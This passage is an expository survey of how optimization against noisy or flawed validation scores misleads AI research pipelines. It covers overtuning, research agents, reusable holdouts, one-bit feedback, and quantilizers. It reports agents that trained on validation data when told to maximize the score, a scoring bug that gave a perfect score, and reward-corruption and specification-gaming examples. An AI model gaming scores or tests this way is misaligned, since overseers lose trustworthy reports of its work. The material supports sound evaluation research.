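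The guarantee holds only if the real angle is no larger than the assumed bound. If it is larger, the search can in the worst case do as badly as it would without a stopping rule. A bound larger than the real angle is safe but stops the search sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the data used to learn the reward, or from a more costly evaluation such as expert judgement.

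A research pipeline could not apply the rule directly, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two training scripts and no reason for research value to be a weighted sum of frequencies. The rule also treats slow gains as the warning sign, whereas a script that trains on the validation images produces a sudden large gain. The rule may work better as a signal to check the score. Karwowski and colleagues propose using the same condition to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. A laboratory could, for example, run a replication once the score's gains slow down.

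### How often real searches go too far

Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training a model, such as the learning rate. Software often chooses them by trying many configurations and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven public collections of such searches, all of which also include test error.

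The incumbent at any point in a search is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent made over the first configuration. Suppose the test error is 20 per cent for the first configuration, 15 per cent for a later incumbent and 16 per cent for the final one. Overtuning is then 1 percentage point, and relative overtuning is 0.2 because the search lost 1 of the 5 points it had gained. A value above 1 means the search ended with a worse configuration than the first.

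About 60 per cent of the searches had no overtuning, so a perfectly timed stop would not have helped them. In 70 per cent of searches, relative overtuning was below 0.1, and in 10 per cent it was above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5 per cent of searches in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001. They vary widely between collections. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their searches. Test error is an estimate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so the real amount of overtuning is probably somewhat smaller than measured.

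A gap between validation and test scores doesn't show that a search went too far, since errors that all configurations share don't affect which one is chosen. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment on 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration, had a larger gap than random search but slightly better test results. For the same reason, the gaps FML-bench found between validation and held-out improvement don't show whether its agents should have stopped sooner.

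An early stopping rule by Makarova and colleagues (2022) ends the search when the noise in the validation score exceeds the improvement still expected. According to Schneider and colleagues, this saves computation with little effect on test performance. Andrew Ng's 1997 method estimates how many configurations the search can compare before overfitting begins, then returns one at a matching percentile of validation performance instead of the top scorer. It beat ordinary selection on noisy artificial data but could be too cautious when there was little noise. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that overtuning may become visible only after a search has tried many configurations, and that the field has no agreed solution.

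### The gap between validation and test in research agents

MLE-bench tests research agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues varied how agents search and what kinds of edits they can make in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025). Their best combination raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6 to 47.7 per cent on a smaller version of the benchmark.

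According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at Meta, the earlier work also found that choosing each final submission by test score instead of validation score would raise medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. So choosing better among programs the agents had already written was worth at least as much as the improvement in search. But no real pipeline can choose by test score, and the figure overstates what a better validation score could achieve, because the same test set decides the medals and choosing by test score also favors programs that happened to do well on that set.

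AIRA2 is a newer agent system in which up to eight workers develop a shared population of programs. It splits the labelled data at random once, before the search starts. The agents train their models on 80 per cent of the data. A separate process scores every program on another 10 per cent, and the agents see the scores but not the labels. The last 10 per cent is kept out of the search and used only to choose the final submission.

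To see what the protocol contributes, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran the system the older way, with agents choosing their own validation procedure and reporting their own scores. They used 30 competitions and measured percentile rank, roughly the share of human competitors the agent beats.

| Hours of search | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
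| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives the protocol's benefit as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but these numbers don't match its results table. The figures used here come from the table.

Based on their plotted curve, Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that performance without the protocol peaks early and then declines, as in the earlier work. But the table shows a plateau, since the fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard errors of about 4 points. The share of attempts that won at least a bronze medal rose slightly over the same two days, from 46.5 to 47.5 per cent.

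Early stopping could not have replaced the protocol. The protocol's advantage was already 16.5 points after three hours, well before any plateau. Without the protocol, performance rose another 13 points between hours 3 and 24, so stopping at three hours would have given up that gain. Stopping at 24 hours would have saved two days of computing but still left the agents 15 points behind those using the protocol.

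### Noise or memorization

Hambardzumyan and colleagues think long searches produced worse programs because of noise in the evaluation, rather than memorization, their term for programs becoming fitted to the particular examples in the validation set. If the agents had been memorizing the 10 per cent of data that guides the search, choosing the final program by its score on that data should have given worse test results as the search went on. Instead, test results kept improving, and they were nearly as good as when the researchers chose by a separate 10 per cent that the search had never used. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

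The researchers count software bugs as noise, along with lucky splits. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, one agent's program stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned an error of exactly 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would keep the program as its best indefinitely. The program is a real example of the rare flawed candidate described earlier, and a longer search has more chances to produce one.

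The comparison changed several things at once, because the protocol fixes the split, hides the labels, takes scoring away from the agents and sets aside data for the final choice. Setting aside data seems to have mattered least, since choosing by either set gave similar results. Schneider and colleagues describe a consistent finding from Lévesque (2018). In that experiment on 118 datasets, setting aside a separate selection set made the final models worse, presumably because it left less data for everything else.

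Lévesque also found that drawing a new random split for each configuration improved results, whereas AIRA2 keeps one split throughout. New splits make each comparison noisier, but they prevent a search from adapting to the quirks of one split. In Lévesque's experiments, the software computed every score the same way, but AIRA2's self-reporting agents did not. Consistent scoring by a separate process may therefore matter more than a fixed split, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not test each on its own. They also warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

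### A validation set of six models

In a smaller experiment, the search did overfit. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) present a speed benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Running every task is expensive, so they asked a coding agent to find a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. The coding agent could change both how to choose the 32 tasks and how to turn the results into a prediction.

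The coding agent had the results of six models. To score a method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models, measured its error on the sixth, and repeated this until each model had been left out once. The coding agent saw the average error and revised its method. The researchers also tested each method on a seventh model, whose results they withheld from the agent throughout.

Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the held-out seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. This suggests that almost none of the apparent improvement was real. The rise of 0.10 is not evidence that the methods got worse, because this was one search with one held-out model and no margins of error. The coding agent could have stopped after its first method without losing accuracy on the seventh model, but it could not have known this from the validation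 errors.

The validation set contained 642 results, but they came from only six models, and the goal was to predict results for a new model. If 34 methods are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the best score will look better than it is by about 2.1 standard errors. That is 0.86σ with six independent cases but only 0.07σ with 1,000, where σ is the standard deviation of the error on a single case. In a typical prediction competition, each example is a separate case, so even a tenth of the data can provide many more than six.

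A search that receives feedback can keep adjusting its method to fit the cases it has, in addition to picking a method that did well by luck. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so a search can find a set that matches six models almost perfectly. An error as small as 0.01 points should itself have raised suspicion, since nobody would expect to predict a new model's score that accurately from 32 tasks.

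Aggarwal and colleagues also controlled the scoring and withheld the final test from the coding agent, much as AIRA2 does. These precautions revealed the overfitting but did not prevent it, because the score that guided the search was still based on six cases. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not establish how many cases are enough.

### When to stop

A pipeline with a reliable check that the search doesn't use can save the search's current winner at several points and apply the check to all of them at the end. Picking the best one by this check also introduces a winner's curse, but a small one, because there are only a few candidates. Checking saved winners protects against a late decline without anyone having to predict when it will start. It doesn't recover the rounds the search used to build on a bad winner, so improving the score that guides the search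 can help more, as it did for AIRA2.

Stopping early is more useful when the score depends on few independent cases and collecting more is impractical. In the coding agent's search, checking results once on an additional model after the first few methods could have avoided most of the rounds. The laboratory would have to make such checks rarely, because a model it consults after every round becomes part of the validation set.

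It is sometimes worth continuing a search after the score stalls. Zou and colleagues built an agent that explores more broadly when its progress stalls, and it outperformed the six other agents in FML-bench. They also found that agents that converged early tended to have better final results, but this is only an association and may partly be because some agents find good programs quickly. A stall suggests trying a different approach if the score is precise, but if the remaining gains are smaller than the noise, further rounds will mostly produce scores that are higher by luck.

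Better data handling cannot remove an AI reviewer's fixed preferences. Optimizing against such a reviewer for a long time can do serious damage, as the falling gold ratings in the creative-writing experiment suggest. Until the laboratory has a better judge, it can have people rate the output at intervals, stop when their ratings begin to fall, and return the version they rated highest.

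## Restricting what the search learns from the score

A search can overfit to a validation set only if it receives information about that set. AIRA2's evaluation hid the labels from its agents but still returned a score for every program, and a long series of scores can reveal a lot about hidden labels. A designer can limit this by returning less information about each program, instead of drawing fewer candidates or stopping the search sooner.

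*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much participants can learn about hidden labels from ordinary scores. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A participant submits random guesses 1,000 times, keeps the 500 or so submissions that scored above 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. These submissions are right on an average of about 50.6 per cent of the labels, but the vote is right on about 61 per cent. On new examples, the vote would be right only half of the time. Rounding the scores to the nearest 1.6 percentage points would not stop the attack.

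### How many bits a validation set can spare

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, bound the risk of misjudging the final script by counting the sequences of replies the search could have received. If everything the search has received from the validation set fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ such sequences. Each leads to one final script, so the search must end with a script from a list of at most 2ᵏ, and this list does not depend on the validation images. If each script on the list has at most a β chance of being misjudged by more than some margin, the chance of misjudging the final script by that much is at most 2ᵏβ.

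With 5,000 images and a margin of 5 percentage points, β is at most 3 in 100 billion. A search could therefore receive 30 bits and its final score would still, with 95 per cent confidence, be within 5 points of the truth. Thirty bits allow 30 yes-or-no replies but only two exact scores, because an accuracy on 5,000 images has 5,001 possible values and can carry up to 12.3 bits. This limit covers the worst case, and ordinary searches exploit far less of the information they receive.

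Dwork and colleagues turned the idea into a reusable holdout, which in the terms used here is a validation set. The analyst sees all the training data but can access the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, the algorithm compares the difference between the training and holdout scores with a threshold that has a little random noise added. If the difference is within the threshold, it returns the training score. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget is used up, it returns no more scores.

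One test of Thresholdout used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. An analyst who checked 10,000 random features against an ordinary holdout and kept the 500 most promising got a classifier that scored over 63 per cent on that holdout. With Thresholdout, the score was no longer inflated. When 20 of the features had a real link to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

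The formal guarantee is much less practical. It allows a huge number of queries, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The constants are also large. For 100 queries, a budget of one, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 5.5 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the theoretical ones are not meant for direct use. Large neural networks also often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their training and holdout scores would nearly always disagree. This would quickly exhaust the budget unless the designer replaced the training score with a better estimate.

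### From the Ladder to a single bit

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where only the best submission so far matters. The Ladder publishes a new, rounded score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores. The random-guess attack gains little because each new record makes the next one harder to reach. The number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

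When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary method. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder barely distorts the ranking, but not that it prevents overfitting. Blum and Hardt also suggest that reusing a holdout often does little harm because analysts who check only whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

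The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel workers that each keep their own best score and share what they learn would probably cause the same problem in a pipeline.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cut the reply to one bit and used it to guide research agents. Their procedure works as follows:

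1. Before the search, the designer fixes a maximum number of queries, T, and a maximum number of improvements, K. The best loss starts at infinity, the count of improvements at zero, and the record of replies is empty.
2. The agent trains a model. It can base its choices only on the training data and the replies so far.
3. The evaluation software computes the model's loss on the validation set without showing it to the agent.
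4. If the loss is below the best so far, the software saves the model and its loss as the new best, adds one to the count and writes a 1 in the record. If not, it writes a 0.
5. The agent receives that digit.
6. The search ends if the count has reached K or the agent has used all T queries. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.
7. The software returns the best model and the record.

This version has no minimum margin, so even a tiny lucky improvement counts. The cap on improvements limits how often that can happen.

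To bound the error, Bertran and colleagues count the possible records. The first model always counts as an improvement. The model at the j-th improvement then depends on which of the remaining T − 1 queries produced the other j − 1 improvements, so there are at most N = C(T − 1, j − 1) possibilities. With n validation examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the measured loss at the j-th improvement is within

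ε = √[ln(2N/δⱼ) / (2n)]

of the true loss, except with probability δⱼ. If the δⱼ for all K improvements add up to 0.05, every interval holds at once with 95 per cent confidence.

With T = 50, K = 7, n = 5,000 and the 0.05 divided equally, each δⱼ is 0.05/7. At the first improvement, N = 1 and ε = √(ln 280 / 10,000), or 2.4 percentage points. At the seventh, N = C(49, 6), about 14 million, and ε is 4.7 points. One-bit replies without a cap on improvements would give about 6.1 points. If the agent received 50 exact accuracies, the same kind of counting would give about 21 points, which is too wide to be useful. The designer has to fix T and K before the search, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrow interval would make the interval invalid.

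When classification accuracy is high, a sharper inequality narrows the intervals. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the final model scored 94 per cent on 5,000 validation images. The sharper inequality shrank the interval around that score from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

### What one-bit feedback cost

Bertran and colleagues compared one-bit feedback with full scores on eight datasets, covering tables, images, text, image generation and reward modelling. Agents based on Claude Opus ran three searches per dataset with each kind of feedback. On all eight datasets, the searches with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as those with full scores, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the agents mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in yes-or-no feedback.

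The full-score searches did not overfit either, so one-bit feedback had little overfitting to prevent. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples for each classification task, and three runs per condition are too few to detect small differences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the restriction did little harm to the search, but it doesn't show that the restriction finds better models. The restriction also gave the classification results a guarantee that full scores could not.

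### Testing whether a result survives compression

The same counting argument suggests testing a strategy after the search has finished by having someone else try to reproduce it from a short description. This should work if the strategy is good for general reasons, but not if it depends on quirks of particular validation examples, because a short description will leave most of them out.

Bertran and colleagues had one agent search using full scores, and a second agent summarise each new best strategy in at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. A third agent received only this description, the training data and some starter code. For 38 of 41 strategies, its validation result was at most 5 per cent worse than the original's in relative terms. Agents given a blank description did only about as well as the original search's first attempt, so the descriptions mattered. But the tolerance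 is generous, since a model with 94 per cent accuracy could lose 4.7 points and still pass.

To make overfitting easy, the researchers then gave the searching agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out one. Reproduction from a 128-token description failed for all 38 and for 6 of the other 64.

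A laboratory could run this test without fresh data, since it compares two results on the validation set that the search has already used. Each result checked requires another round of agent work and training. The perfect detection rate may not carry over to subtler cases, because these agents had overfitted blatantly and the 102 checkpoints came from searches on only eight tasks.

Both methods may fail to block information that the language model learned in pre-training. If the model has memorized part of a public validation set, that information reaches the search without passing through the replies or the description. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely in their experiments, because the agents improved gradually and very short descriptions worked less well, but they say that only data collected after the model's training could properly address the problem.

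The bound also covers only sampling error, which is the difference between the score on these examples and the average score on all examples of the same kind. It does not protect against a score that measures the wrong thing. If an AI reviewer prefers long papers, an agent can discover this from a few one-bit replies. The resulting strategy would also pass the compression test, because "write longer papers with more ablation tables" is a very short description that a second agent could follow to get the same inflated grade.

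### Repeated selection on a small set

The guarantees for one-bit feedback rely on thousands of validation examples. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops that often had only 16. In each generation, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions. The loop scores them on a small selection set, reused in every generation, and the best new version replaces the current one if it scores higher. The paper measures true value on 600 held-out questions.

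In the main experiment, the model that wrote the instructions was shown mistakes only from questions outside the selection set, and it never saw a score. The selection set affected the loop only by determining which of four candidates, if any, was chosen, which conveys at most 2.3 bits per generation. After 20 generations with a 16-question selection set, the final score still exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Restricting what the loop learns from the score helps little when the selection set is so small that a few lucky answers can decide each choice.

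Hu and Tang extend the single-round winner's curse to this setting. Suppose the true effects of the candidates vary with standard deviation s, and each measurement has its own error with standard deviation e. The gain of the best of K candidates over the incumbent is then overstated by an average of

m(K) · e² / √(s² + e²) + E[c],

where m(K) is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The error c is common to all candidates in a generation, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same questions. On fresh questions it averages zero. If s and e are both 7 points, which is plausible for 16 questions, the best of four candidates is overstated by 5.1 points. With 256 questions e falls to 1.75 points and the overstatement to 0.4.

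The formula describes the top candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it, and acceptance makes the bias worse when most changes are harmful. Suppose a candidate is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the error in its measured gain. The loop accepts it only if the error adds more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The average error of an accepted candidate is therefore the mean of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds 1, which is 0.242/0.159, or about 1.53 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the measured gain averages 5.3 points when the loop accepts a change that makes the true result 10 points worse.

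Harmful changes were common. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on the current instruction.

### How a lucky incumbent becomes locked in

When a loop reuses its questions, an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60 per cent gets 13 of 16 questions right and becomes the incumbent. A later candidate with a true accuracy of 70 per cent must get at least 14 right to replace it, and has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so if its luck is independent of the incumbent's. If both were scored on 16 fresh questions, the candidate would win about 66 per cent of the time. When the questions are reused, the candidate may share some of the incumbent's luck, because both answer the same ones.

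Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It works like a hidden acceptance threshold, which can keep out real improvements as well as harmful changes. Their data are consistent with it, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. With 16 questions, the measured gains of changes accepted in the first generation were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 their model predicts. Changes accepted later were compared with an incumbent already chosen on the same questions, and their gains were too high by 5.2 points, whereas a model that assumes fresh questions predicts 9.7.

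Drawing new questions every generation would remove lock-in, but it did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with 64 questions. Loops with new questions accepted twice as many changes as loops that reused their questions, and their final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. With only three runs of each kind, this is weak evidence that an incumbent that is hard to replace may sometimes be useful when most changes are bad.

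### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One remedy is to require a larger measured gain before accepting a change. If proposed changes have an average true effect of μ with standard deviation s, and the measured gain has independent noise with standard deviation u, the best rule for a single decision is to accept only gains above −μu²/s². For μ = −7, s = 7 and u = 10 points, the threshold is 14 points. Using sixteen times as many questions would reduce u to 2.5 points and the threshold to 0.9. Accepting every positive gain, which Hu and Tang call the greedy rule, is optimal only when the average true effect is zero.

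They compared several rules with 16 questions, first on isolated decisions using fresh questions, then over whole runs using a reused set of questions. The table shows changes in held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

| Rule | Accepts the top candidate if | One decision | Whole run, relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | its measured gain is positive | −0.47 | – |
| McNemar test | its lead on questions where it and the incumbent differ is significant at 5 per cent | +0.06 | about −5 |
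| Select-then-confirm | it wins on half of the questions and beats the incumbent on the other half | +0.06 | −1.6 |
| Bayes gate | its measured gain is positive and stays positive after shrinkage based on a pilot run | +0.28 | −2.1 |

The stricter rules made better decisions when each decision was judged on its own, mainly because they accepted changes less often. The Bayes gate accepted a change in 8 per cent of decisions and the greedy rule in 44 per cent, but nearly three in five of the changes accepted under each rule were harmful.

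None of the stricter rules beat greedy over whole runs. The McNemar test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, while greedy accepted 69. The test therefore missed most of the large early gains on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type. The other two rules also did worse than greedy, but their deficits have standard errors of about 1 point and could be due to chance. One explanation is that lock-in had already made the greedy loops conservative, so a further threshold mostly blocked real improvements.

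Using more questions helped on TREC, where going from 16 to 256 raised the greedy loop's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller of two models and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger. There was no clear benefit on the GSM8K word problems. More questions also use up the evaluation budget faster. GEPA, a program that evolves instructions from a pool of earlier ones, improved TREC accuracy by about 19 points with either 16 or 256 validation questions, given the same number of evaluations. With 16 questions, it made about ten times as many attempts at new instructions, which apparently made up for the noisier choices. But its own validation scores with 16 questions showed a gain of 38.8 points, twice the real one.

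For a laboratory that mainly wants to know how much a loop has gained, an audit is more reliable than a stricter rule. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. For a loop with 16 questions, this audit took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

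## Choosing at random among good candidates

Under most of the limits described so far, the pipeline still picks the top-scoring candidate. It can instead score any number of candidates and pick at random among those that score well, much as some funders award grants by lottery. With random selection, one inflated score no longer determines which candidate is picked.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

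A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by proxy score. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the reference distribution consists of actions people would plausibly take, an agent that picks from the best tenth is unlikely to do anything as strange as causing a crash.

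Suppose that each candidate x has a hidden cost C(x), which is never negative and which the score ignores. Let c be the average cost under the reference distribution Q. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every candidate in the top fraction by 1/q and never picks the rest. Its probabilities P therefore satisfy P(x) ≤ Q(x)/q for every candidate (with a small adjustment for ties), and

Σ P(x)C(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(x)C(x) = c/q.

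With q = 0.1, the expected harm from a quantilizer's choice is at most ten times that from a random candidate, no matter which candidates are harmful. If one script in 1,000 is flawed, the quantilizer picks a flawed script at most 1 per cent of the time, however high the flawed scripts score.

No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. A rule that made some candidate more than 1/q times as likely as before would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that candidate. Within this limit, a rule maximizes expected score by making the highest-scoring candidates 1/q times as likely as before, which is what the quantilizer does.

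A pipeline cannot rank everything its generator might produce, but it can draw 1,000 scripts and pick one of the top 100 at random, and the guarantee still holds. The 1,000 scripts have an expected total cost of 1,000c, and each has at most a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the expected cost of the selected script is at most 10c. Best-of-10 has the same limit, since it makes no script more than ten times as likely as the generator does.

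### Comparison with best-of-n

In the normal model, the candidates in the top fraction q have an average true value of r · φ(z)/q, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the score that a fraction q of candidates exceed. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.1, this is 0.5 × 0.1755/0.1, or 0.88 standard deviations. The table compares this gain with that of best-of-n.

| Rule | Largest factor by which a candidate can become more likely | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true value |
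|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.77 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.88 |
| Best-of-26 | 26 | 2.30 | 0.99 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/26 | 26 | 3.26 | 1.09 |

The quantilizer gains more than best-of-n for a given limit on the factor by which any candidate's probability can increase, but best-of-n gains more for a given KL divergence. Best-of-10 multiplies probability by 10 only at the very top of the ranking, while the quantilizer does so throughout the top tenth. KL divergence depends on the average logarithm of this factor, so the quantilizer has the higher divergence.

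Limiting the factor works better than limiting KL divergence if the danger is a rare candidate that does great harm. A cap on KL divergence alone gives little protection. If one script in 1,000 is flawed, a rule with a divergence of 2.3 nats could pick a flawed script up to 43 per cent of the time, compared with at most 1 per cent for the quantilizer and 2.6 per cent for best-of-26. Limiting KL divergence is more useful if true value declines gradually as the choice moves away from the generator's usual output, as it did in OpenAI's measurements with reward models.

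The quantilizer has to score more candidates. Picking at random from the top two of 20 scripts gains 0.82 standard deviations, and reaching 0.88 takes hundreds of scripts. Randomizing also gives up value if the errors are normal and do no special harm. The top scorer among 1,000 scripts then gains 1.62, nearly twice as much as a random pick from the top tenth, which is one reason critics think limited optimization sacrifices too much.

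When the errors are not harmless, random choice can beat the best cap. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, best-of-n picked a good idea at most 73 per cent of the time, while picking at random among the five-eighths of ideas that score above 2 succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In the example where one script in 1,000 is flawed and worth −1, the best cap gave an average true value of 1.04, while a quantilizer reaches 1.12 at about q = 0.013.

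Setting q too low is dangerous, though. In the same example, the average falls to 0.98 at q = 0.005, to 0.34 at q = 0.002, and to −1 at q = 0.001, because at that last setting the top fraction consists entirely of flawed scripts. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a designer who keeps tightening the choice may see performance improve until it suddenly fails.

### A safe reference distribution, and a single choice

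The guarantee only limits how much worse the choice can be than a random candidate. If 10 per cent of a generator's scripts are flawed and all of them outscore the sound ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks a flawed script. The rule therefore works better against rare flaws than against common biases. An AI reviewer that overrates long papers will fill the top tenth with long papers, and choosing among them at random does not help.

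Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c. A laboratory can check a random sample of candidates, but the resulting limit is loose. If a sample of 100 scripts contains no flawed ones, the true share of flawed scripts could still be 3 per cent, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might then pick a flawed script 30 per cent of the time. The estimate also stops being valid if developers train the generator on the score, because the reference distribution then already contains the effects of selection.

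Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a script leaks validation data only if one change merges two data files and another removes a check, and each change appears in 1 per cent of proposals. Random choice at two stages would combine them once in 10,000 runs. If both changes raise the score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each stage picks each change up to 10 per cent of the time, and both up to once in 100 runs. The risk can therefore grow by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for a single stage, and over four stages the factor could be 10,000.

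If the harms from separate choices add up, the total still grows by at most a factor of 1/q, so the problem arises only when choices are harmful in combination. A pipeline could avoid it by generating complete runs without selection and quantilizing once among the finished results, but it would lose the benefit of building on good intermediate work. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the rule to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that harms are independent in a way that rules out harmful combinations.

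### Quantilizing when some rewards are corrupt

A household robot might get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* to introduce agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. They prove that no agent can reliably do well without assumptions about which readings could be wrong, because the robot cannot tell whether its reading is wrong in the shower or in the kitchen.

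They then assume that at most a share e of states are corrupt and that high rewards are common. Specifically, rewards run from 0 to 1, and for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of states have a true reward of δ or more. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In the worst case, all the corrupt states are among these and are really worth 0. The chance of picking one is then at most e/(1 − δ), and the average true reward is at least

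δ · [1 − e/(1 − δ)].

This has a maximum of (1 − √e)², at δ = 1 − √e. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94, while an agent that always seeks the highest observed reward may get almost nothing.

Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random. It helps because the errors are concentrated in the high-scoring states that a maximizer picks. So it can help against a bug that gives a perfect score, but not against ordinary luck in a validation score.

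The outcome also depends on what the agent randomizes over. In one of their examples, a single action leads to an honest state and many others lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states ends up there half the time. Similarly, if 19 of a pipeline's top 20 scripts are variants of one data leak, picking a script at random selects the leak 95 per cent of the time. The pipeline should therefore group the variants before it draws.

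### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true value as the score plus a hidden part, and asks which rule has the best worst case. The answer depends on how far the hidden part can go in each direction:

- If the score can overstate true value without limit but can understate it only by a fixed amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
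- If it can understate without limit but overstate only by a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes either from taking the top scorer or from picking at random from the whole reference distribution.
- If there is no limit in either direction, only random choice from the whole distribution has any guarantee.

The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't hold if hidden benefits are unlimited, because they can offset hidden harm in the average. A generator may look safe on average because a few brilliant ideas with low scores make up for many harmful ones with high scores. The quantilizer would then keep the harmful ideas and discard the brilliant ones. This may well happen in research, since a score can easily miss a rare result of great value.

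Even in the favourable case, the gain has to outweigh the extra risk. In *When to use quantilization*, an online essay, Carey says that quantilization beats plain imitation of the reference distribution only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. In the normal model with r = 0.5, if hidden costs average 0.02 standard deviations, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees a net gain of 0.88 − 0.2, or 0.68. If they average 0.2, even the best choice of q, about 0.5, guarantees a net gain of roughly zero.

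Carey tested the rule on three simulated control tasks with deliberately poor scores. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but the score measured only how far right the car was. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human demonstrations with the highest scores. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the score did badly on the real objective, and the quantilizers did better.

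The quantilizers compared less favourably with imitating all the demonstrations. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in a hopping task, with q = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey notes that the agents only approximate a true quantilizer because they learn from a sample of demonstrations. The pinball data contained 380 games, so the top 1 per cent is about four games.

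### Soft best-of-n

A quantilizer treats everything above its threshold alike. Soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced for language models, favours higher scores without always taking the highest. It draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability

exp(λSᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λSⱼ).

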